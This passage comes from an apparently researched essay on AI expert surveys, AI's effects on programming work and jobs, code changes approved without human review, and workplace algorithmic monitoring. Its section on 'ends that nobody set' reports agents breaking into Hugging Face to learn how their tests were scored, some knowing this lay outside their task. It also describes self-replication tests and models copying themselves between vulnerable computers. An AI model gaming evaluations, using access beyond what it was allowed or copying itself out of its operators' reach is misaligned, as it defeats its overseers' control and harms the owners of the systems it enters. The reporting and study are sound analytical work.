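| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in every survey it is more than fifty years later. Grace and colleagues don't know why, though they point out two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents to the question about occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a machine replacing a nursery teacher, for example, may well lead someone to give a later date. The examples may have corrected careless first guesses or made people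 dwell on unusually hard cases, so it isn't clear which date deserves more trust.

A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. In 2023, half the respondents received a list of years and gave the probability that machines would be able to do every task by each year. The other half received a list of probabilities and gave a year for each. The first group put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. That move was probably real, though, since even 34 years was shorter than the 2022 combined forecast of 37 years.

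AI Impacts' method of combining answers can also hide disagreement. It fits a probability curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. Suppose that 51 of 100 researchers are certain of 2035 and the other 49 are certain of 2100. The combined date is 2035, but if two people switch to 2100, it becomes 2100. Real answers are more evenly spread, so a few changed answers would move the combined date less, but it may still be a date few respondents believe in.

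Some of the survey's shorter-range forecasts already look doubtful. In 2023, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad problems are easier than research, but the result suggests the respondents misjudged which kinds of work are hard for machines.

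AI Impacts also asked about two steps that could lead from human-level AI to succession. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of reaching human level, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Respondents also estimated the chance that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median estimate was below 50% for only one of them, "take actions to attain power".

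### Estimates of extinction and disempowerment

Each respondent in 2023 answered one of three versions of the question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. For the version about AI in general, the median probability was 5%, and 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. For the version in which the cause was people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%, and 51% gave at least 10%. For the version with a 100-year limit, the median was 5%, and 41% gave at least 10%.

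Disaster through loss of control is one form of disaster from AI, so it cannot be more likely than all the forms together. The respondents as a group therefore erred in giving it a higher median, but the error is smaller than it seems because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%. If slightly under half of them answer 10% or more, the median can be 5%, and if a few more do, it jumps to 10%.

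Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general question also doubled between surveys, reaching 10% in 2024. But the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so the typical researcher probably didn't become twice as worried. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gives very high figures. Across all three versions of the question in 2024, 26% of respondents put the chance of disaster at 25% or more.

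Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines reported the 2023 result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The survey question also covered disempowerment, and nobody can tell from the answers how respondents divided their 5% between the two outcomes.

The answers may also mix forecasts with values. AI Impacts asked all respondents to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, and gave extinction as an example of the worst. The mean for the worst outcome was 9%, well below the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment. The format may explain the difference, since people dividing 100% among options tend to give something to each. A reader of *AI Impacts Survey*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested another way to reconcile similar answers: some respondents may think severe disempowerment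 would be good. A successionist could, without contradiction, give succession a high probability and an extremely bad outcome a low one.

### Who chooses to answer

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take part. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. If 47% of the 15% who responded gave at least a 10% chance of disaster, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7% to 92%. If, more realistically, those who didn't respond were half as likely to give such an answer, the share would be about 27%, still a large minority.

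AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by paying people to take part and revealing little about the subject beforehand, and it found that most groups responded at similar rates. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so enthusiasts and alarmists did not dominate the sample. However, people who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. This could be because reflection increases worry or because people who are already worried reflect more.

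Surveying a self-selected group can greatly change the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted AI Impacts' general question for people attending an event on the subject. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers two years earlier. The Harvard question also asked people to assume that AI development would continue unimpeded, but that assumption alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

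Experts' views also vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at leading AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. Company researchers may know more about the newest systems, but optimists may also choose to work at these companies. AI Impacts probably surveys too few company researchers, because the companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its sample.

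A researcher can think disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment in which 241 models were asked AI Impacts' general question verbatim. The models learned from human writing, including reports of these surveys, so counting them as additional experts would mostly count the same opinions again. Their agreement with the latest human median is therefore almost no evidence that 10% is right.

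### The Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether debate would bring forecasters closer to agreement. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The participants were superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and disease. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. They had an incentive to persuade one another.

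Karger, who led the study, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the organisers asked separately about extinction and about catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. The median estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100 were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, figures that Grace and colleagues reproduce.

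The AI experts' median is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%. It overlaps slightly with the superforecasters' interval, which ran from 0.10% to 0.75%. For an AI catastrophe on the smaller scale, the median was 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters. Both groups therefore thought that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors. The extinction figures exclude futures in which those survivors live under machines.

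The tournament's figures are lower than those from AI Impacts partly because it didn't count disempowerment and only covered the period to 2100. Wording may also have mattered. In a separate experiment by the tournament's researchers, college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Their estimates were far lower when they first saw the odds of some other rare events. Experts are more used to probabilities, but even they have little practice at telling a 1% chance of extinction from a 0.1% chance.

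According to Longterm Wiki, few participants updated their views over months of argument, despite the incentives. About half the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed to the end were not a typical sample.

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, so the organisers instead measured how well participants predicted one another's forecasts. Those who did this better gave lower estimates of risk. But a person can predict opinions well without knowing whether those opinions are right.

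Some of the tournament's short-range questions about AI have since been resolved. Superforecasters had given the AI advances that happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*. Both groups underestimated these advances, superforecasters more so. However, the comparison favours forecasters who give high probabilities, because it covers only events that happened. Someone who had given every possible advance a 90% chance would have beaten both groups on it, so a fair test must also include the advances that did not happen.

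The experts did better on these questions, but that is a reason to trust them more about 2100 only if accuracy over a few years goes with accuracy over many decades, and no one can check whether it does. In Epoch AI's survey about 2025, people who expected full automation early forecast that year about as well as people who expected it late, which gives some reason for doubt.

The Forecasting Research Institute then held a smaller, more intensive debate, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, between 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The participants discussed the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which this time included a severe fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. This broader definition is closer to the successor claim, but because the participants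 were chosen for their opposing views, their average does not measure expert opinion. The two groups' views again converged little over two months of discussion.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Such a system might be unable to repair a power line, so this milestone is less demanding than AI Impacts' two milestones and further from machines succeeding humanity.

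The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Newspapers can easily misreport 2050 as the year by which AGI is as likely as not. Experts gave a 50% chance by 2050 only on the condition that AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance is about

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%.

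They gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition, or about 60% overall. The overall chance therefore passes 50% between those years, probably in the late 2050s. This estimate is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions.

The panel's questions can also be hard to report accurately. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute presented one result as experts' probability of very rapid AI progress by 2030, then corrected the wording after criticism. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that rapid progress best described events. An expert could be sure that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

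The panel has already underestimated one measure of progress. When the survey began on 20 April, the best AI system could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected this horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey began, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results with a horizon of 3.1 hours, which was already most of the increase expected by the end of the year.

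The experts also gave 2030 as the median year for a horizon of 8 hours. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours and growing from 3.4 to 8 hours each take about 1.2 doublings, yet their answers imply that the first step would take eight months and the second at least three years. They may have expected a sudden slowdown, but more likely they answered the questions without comparing them. The institute has concluded that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

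This criticism applies to software tests, and correcting for it would bring the panel's AGI date forward by an unknown amount. It doesn't show that the experts are wrong about how machines will change society. In the same survey, they gave an average chance of 11% that by 2040 AI would reach the top level of the scale, mattering as much as the rise of humans, though a technology could be that important and still be under human control.

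### How people argue about machine takeover

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if the experts agreed, their shared forecast would still be very uncertain.

Some of the disagreement about later events comes from disagreement about earlier ones they depend on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which people estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. AI forecasting experts gave 20% and superforecasters 8%. When superforecasters assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, their estimate rose to 18%, so much of the gap was about whether AI would reach that level.

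*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied such arguments on a larger scale. It used language models to break guests' statements about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast into premises, each of which was a fact, a forecast, a definition, a value judgement or a claim about cause and effect. The models then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for disagreements that did not follow from any other disagreement.

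On existential risk, 40% of these basic disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and only 11% about values. On jobs, 48% were about forecasts, mainly whether AI would create new work as earlier machines did. People therefore seem to disagree about the successor and job-replacement claims for somewhat different reasons, and evidence that settled one dispute might not settle the other.

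The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disagree about existential risk from AI, though both think extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and argues that good AI systems will protect people from bad ones, as spam filters do. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can keep a self-modifying system free of dangerous errors forever, and that one such error could be final. Other pessimists most often argued that a superintelligence would have goals with no place for people. Optimists replied that no credible path to superintelligence is in sight, or that machines lack the drives that evolution gave to animals. Boudry and Friederich disagree with Hendrycks on this last point.

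The percentages are less reliable than the examples. Podcast guests are not a random sample, and the language models had to supply unstated premises for three-quarters of the conclusions. Two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, which is evidence that the models extracted the arguments well, but not that they sorted the disagreements correctly. Values may also seem unimportant because hardly any guest welcomes human extinction, and they would probably matter more in a debate with successionists.

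If people mostly disagree about causes and forecasts, evidence should in principle bring them together. Koçak and colleagues think it can, although the tournament and the smaller debate did little to bring participants together. One reason may be the lack of feedback, which Shanteau's work on expertise identified as a problem. Sarma and colleagues find that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities are well calibrated. Forecasters can check LeCun's prediction of gradual progress year by year, but they cannot test his claim that good AI systems would contain a hostile superintelligence until one exists, and if Yampolskiy is right, it will then be too late to use the result.

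## What AI systems already do in place of people

Researchers can partly test the claim that AI will replace people by observing what it does at work today, though they cannot yet observe a superintelligence. AI can take a person's place to four degrees: doing a task, doing a whole job, making a decision that nobody reviews, or pursuing goals that nobody set.

AI can replace people in a bank's lending office to different degrees. It does a task when it drafts a credit report for a loan officer, and a job when the bank no longer needs the officer. It makes an unreviewed decision when it approves a loan and nobody checks the approval. It would be pursuing its own goals if it started lending, without being asked, to companies that build computers for it. These changes need not come in order, since a bank could keep all its loan officers and still stop checking most approvals. Each degree therefore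 needs its own evidence.

### Tasks

The best evidence about tasks comes from programming, because programmers adopted AI early and their software records each step of the work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that write code alongside the person; and agents that complete an assigned piece of work alone.

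Developers who adopted all three kinds produced far more code, but the gain shrank at each step towards a finished program.

| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for a program) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions issued for use) | 1.3 times |

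Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review the changes and launch the program. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. This number measures how easily one input can stand in for another, and 0.25 is low. If the two inputs have equal weight, a standard formula for output is

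Y = (½Xᵖ + ½Hᵖ)^(1/p), where p = (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3.

Here X is the amount of code, H is the human effort spent on checking and launching it, and both start at 1. If X doubles while H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If X grows without limit, output rises by only 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the example shows how AI could write all the code while people remain indispensable. The 26% limit would disappear if AI could also check and launch the code.

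Few people use the additional programs. On three of four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the new apps are poor or people need more time to discover them. Their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses one software company's internal records to follow 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09.

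Part of that rise came from changes that affected the whole company. To separate these from the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods give average gains of about 14% to 18%, and the higher figure is not statistically significant, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools, which probably makes its gains larger than most companies could expect.

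Demirer and colleagues note that most studies of AI in fields such as customer support, law, consulting and writing have found gains of 15% to 50%, usually with older tools. But in one randomised trial from 2025, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI.

### Jobs

By the end of He and colleagues' study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Its total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times the earlier level, and the number per active developer to 2.09 times, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting code. Some of them may have been managers who had written little code before, and the company might have been growing anyway. Even so, the company still employed and needed programmers after AI had taken over most of the code writing.

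*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no evidence of widespread job losses in the wider economy. It used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at the firms in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

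Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that AI has taken a fifth of young people's jobs. The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

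The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in those where they mostly use it as an aid. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what new graduates have, and makes the practical experience of older staff more valuable. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain.

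Economists disagree about what caused the fall in early-career hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They note that the occupations most exposed to AI are often those that people can do from home. When they tested AI exposure alone, they found that it was associated with a fall in early-career hiring. When they tested it together with exposure to remote work, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

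The Harvard economist David Deming finds the timing persuasive evidence that AI didn't start the decline in junior hiring. In his Forked Lightning newsletter post *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, he observes that the relative decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. Companies were also slow to adopt AI. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* cites a US Census Bureau survey in which only 3.7% of firms reported using AI in September 2023. Some employees were probably using ChatGPT without their firms reporting it, but nobody could have used it in early 2022. Use has since spread, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which close to half of American workers use AI.

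Several findings also point to causes besides AI. A New York Fed analysis described in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) linked rising unemployment among young graduates to remote work, not AI. The economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026). EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026).

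Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap persists when they account for interest rates and remote work. It has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Remote work would not obviously explain why the decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI as a substitute. But they accept that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than their payroll data. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

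The decline started too early for AI to have set it off, but the gap may have widened later for other reasons. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, so they miss the latest widening. AI probably explains some of the recent gap, but no study has established how much. Even if AI explained the whole gap, that would mean employers had stopped hiring some beginners in some occupations, which is far from replacing most human workers.

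### Decisions that nobody reviews

A company can keep its staff and still leave more decisions to software. In programming, one such decision is whether to accept a change to a working program. Traditionally, another programmer reads the change first. At the company that He and colleagues studied, this check became much less common.

| Share of pull requests | Before the doubling target | By the end of the study |
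|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

By the end, nearly a third of code changes had no human reviewer. The author could still have read the code before submitting it, but authors now often had an AI tool write it, and in many cases another AI tool was the only independent check.

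The remaining human reviews may also have become more deferential. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Many reviewers probably read less closely, because each had about twice as many pull requests to review and the typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. Some who approved without comment may still have read the change carefully and found nothing wrong.

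Harari expects people to hand authority to algorithms after finding that these choose better than they do. This company's experience suggests that a heavy workload can also lead people to hand over authority, even if nobody has decided that the software has better judgement. The company saw little immediate harm. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers warn that these measures would miss many faults, including code that becomes hard to maintain. Still, managers who see no damage after dropping a check have little reason to bring it back.

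Public software projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, so its results bear on how closely people check AI's contribution to AI research. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, perhaps because a few prolific people account for many of the unreviewed changes.

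The rate was lowest for people who run fleets of AI agents, falling below 30%. But their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents came into use, so AI can explain at most part of the difference between them and other programmers.

People who review AI work don't always defer to it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. The survey also cites a finding that many AI-written pull requests get no review, and that AI agents do a substantial part of the reviewing for the rest. Both findings can be true, since people may question AI closely in the cases they examine and leave many others unexamined.

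Outside programming, the evidence is more indirect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI agents to financial services. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a growing share of the tools published between December 2024 and July 2025 let agents carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, instead of only reading and analysing data. AISI did not check whether the tools worked as claimed, and their existence doesn't show how much money people let agents move.

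The institute also asked nearly 2,500 British voters about their use of chatbots. The results imply that about 13% of eligible voters used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In Harari's scenario, people let algorithms choose how they vote, but voters who ask a chatbot for information still make the choice themselves. In AISI's experiments, using a chatbot affected people's political knowledge in almost the same way as searching the internet.

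In all these cases, people still chose the purpose. A software company that lets AI approve code is trying to sell software, and it can bring back human review if it is willing to work more slowly. Programmers and their managers still have this power, though the argument for gradual disempowerment gives reasons to doubt that people would keep it if nobody needed their labour.

### Ends that nobody set

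An AI system that breaks its operators' rules may still be pursuing the goal they gave it, rather than one that nobody set. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the best-documented case for testing this distinction.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate the attack at its offices. They concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part, and that the main motive seemed to be to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. OpenAI had given the agents the goal of passing the tests, and they pursued it by means nobody had authorised. Some agents joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their assigned task.

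Some agents fit this account less well because they took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tests, to get information that would help the others. An agent concerned only with its own score would have had no reason to do this. But the group was still trying to pass tests, and its activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended, so their behavior is not evidence of a goal that lasted beyond the test.

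The conclusion about motive is provisional. The investigators had more than a thousand very long records to examine and relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable. They also inferred motives largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

A system with lasting goals of its own would also need a way to keep running after its operators tried to stop it, such as copying itself to computers they don't control. UK AISI tests some of the abilities that self-copying would require. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

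The tests are simplified, and UK AISI judged that the models it tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The models were better at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, than at setting up copies and keeping them running. A real attempt would also have to succeed at every stage without anyone noticing. If a system had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would have about a 13% chance (0.6⁴) of completing them all.

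According to UK AISI, a model that cannot do all the component tasks in the tests probably cannot replicate by itself, but a model that can do them all might still fail to replicate. The institute has also found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves without instructions. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that the results do not predict the future or assess current real-world risks.

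AISI's results cover models released up to October 2025, and newer ones are more capable. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that researchers have since seen AI models copy themselves between vulnerable computers in tests, though outside experts were more worried about criminals using such models than about models acting on their own.

A machine that copied itself would still depend on people for power and repairs. If an escaped copy did nothing useful for the owner of the computers it ran on, it would also have to stay hidden or pay to use them.

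## What became of the forecast of algorithmic monitoring

Companies and governments already want to run AI systems that watch people, so this kind of monitoring can happen without an AI escaping human control. The monitoring claim is therefore the part of the forecast that people can best check today.

Harari ties the claim to an outlook he calls dataism, a word the columnist David Brooks had used in 2013 for the growing faith in data. In Harari's version, dataists believe that the universe consists of flows of data and that a thing's value depends on what it contributes to processing them. In Noema's *Human History ‘Will End When Men Become Gods’*, he describes dataism as a shift of authority from kings, popes and people's own feelings to data.

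Shoshana Zuboff, of Harvard Business School, made a related forecast in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She argues that internet companies treat records of people's behaviour as free raw material, turn them into predictions, and sell the predictions to advertisers and other businesses. Companies can be most certain of their predictions when they help cause the behaviour, so she expects them to move from watching people to influencing them. Unlike Harari, who describes the algorithms themselves gaining authority, Zuboff sees the power as belonging to the companies that own them.

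Both forecasts involve the same three steps. Somebody collects data on what people do, an algorithm uses the data to predict what they will do next, and somebody acts on the prediction to change their behavior. The evidence is strongest for the first step.

### Collecting the data

A mobile phone continually reveals its position to the network. In a robbery case that reached the US Supreme Court in 2018, the government had obtained 127 days of one suspect's phone records, containing 12,898 locations, about 101 a day. The phone company had stored the records before anybody asked for them, and no detective had followed the suspect. The court ruled that police generally need a warrant for such records. Police forces also identify strangers with software from Clearview AI, an American company that has copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet.

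These cases show what is possible, but not how many people live under algorithmic monitoring. The best counts concern workplaces. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* describes a survey in which more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries reported whether their firms had any of 15 kinds of software for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. A study for the European Commission, reported by Desmarais (2025) for Euronews, found that a quarter of European workplaces automate decisions that managers used to make. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) and Eurofound's *A new world of work* each describe a survey of workers.

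| Survey | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Firms with at least one of the 15 tools | 90% in the United States, 79% in four European countries, 40% in Japan |
| Study reported by Desmarais | Workplaces that automate managers' decisions | 25% |
| Joint Research Centre | Workers whose hours a digital system records | 37% |
| Joint Research Centre | Workers whom cameras monitor | 14% |
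| Eurofound | Workers whose performance a computer program monitors to some or a large extent | 17% |

The figures differ mostly because the surveys counted different things. The OECD included software that only gathers data on workers, such as an electronic timesheet, and it acknowledges that this broad definition raises its figures. A firm also counts as an adopter even if it uses a single tool that affects only a few employees. If eight of ten equally large firms each track a fifth of their staff, 80% of firms monitor workers, but only 16% of workers are monitored.

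The workers' answers give a better idea of how closely software monitors them. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre used a survey of more than 70,000 workers in all 27 EU countries (European Commission, 2025). It placed 39% of workers in groups with neither digital monitoring nor algorithmic management, and only 2% in the group subject to all four main types: tracking of movements, tracking of computer use, automatic instructions and automatic evaluation. Close monitoring may be more common in the United States, where more than three-quarters of managers said their firms provided at least ten of the 15 tools.

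Monitoring is also much more common than automatic management. Software sets the working hours of 24% of EU workers and assigns tasks to 21%. Eurofound's figures are lower, at 10% and 16%, perhaps because it asked whether a program determined hours and tasks to a meaningful extent. Firms are more cautious about using software to punish workers than to reward them. In the OECD's survey, 23% of managers reported software that rewards good work and 14% reported software that punishes poor work.

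Monitoring may affect workers even if no algorithm acts on the data. The Joint Research Centre (2026) found that workers tracked by cameras, wearable sensors or GPS tend to have less autonomy, more intense work and less flexible hours, whether or not their workplace also uses algorithmic management. This association could arise partly because employers track drivers and factory workers, who often had little autonomy before they were tracked.

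### Predicting behaviour

Harari's favourite evidence that algorithms can know people well was a 2015 study of Facebook users, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell. The study's 86,220 volunteers had completed a 100-question personality test. A computer model estimated their scores from their Likes, the pages and other items they had marked as liked on Facebook. Friends estimated the same traits by filling in a questionnaire. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for the friends' estimates (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation).

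*New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends* reports that the model needed 10 Likes to do better than a colleague, 70 for a friend, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227.

The comparison somewhat favours the model. Friends answered only ten questions, which makes their ratings less precise. Accuracy was also measured against the volunteer's own opinion, so a friend who saw that a man was less agreeable than he believed would have been rated less accurate. For the same reason, the comparison cannot show that a computer knows people better than they know themselves. Another result in the study comes closer to showing this, because the model's personality estimates predicted some outcomes better than the volunteers' own personality scores did. But a personality score is an indirect measure of something like drug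 use, which the volunteer already knows about.

Predicting what will happen to people is harder. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, used a study that had followed thousands of American children born around 2000. They gave 160 teams up to 12,942 pieces of information on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams also received six outcomes at age 15 for half the families, and had to predict the same outcomes for the rest. Among them were the child's school grades, eviction from the family home, and whether the main carer had lost a job. Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions by

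R² = 1 − (squared errors of the prediction ÷ squared errors from guessing the average for everyone).

A perfect prediction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error is about 11% smaller (1 − √0.8) than it would be if you guessed the average, and at 0.05 it is about 2.5% smaller. A simple four-variable model did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many others. Its variables were three facts about the mother at the child's birth and one earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

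These results conflict less with the Facebook study than they seem to. An R² of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, which is not far below that study's 0.56. The tasks differ more, because Likes and a personality test describe the same person at about the same time, while an eviction depends on landlords, employers and accidents over several years.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) warns against concluding from the contest that lives are inherently unpredictable, because larger, more informative datasets might give better results. It accepts the narrower conclusion that predictions from the data usually available will be poor, especially for young people and marginalised groups.

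In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026), Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues checked whether the six outcomes had been unusually difficult to predict. They predicted 484 outcomes from the same study and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. A few outcomes were much more predictable. The best model for a teenager's height had an R² of 0.62, but a model using only the child's sex and height at age nine did as well.

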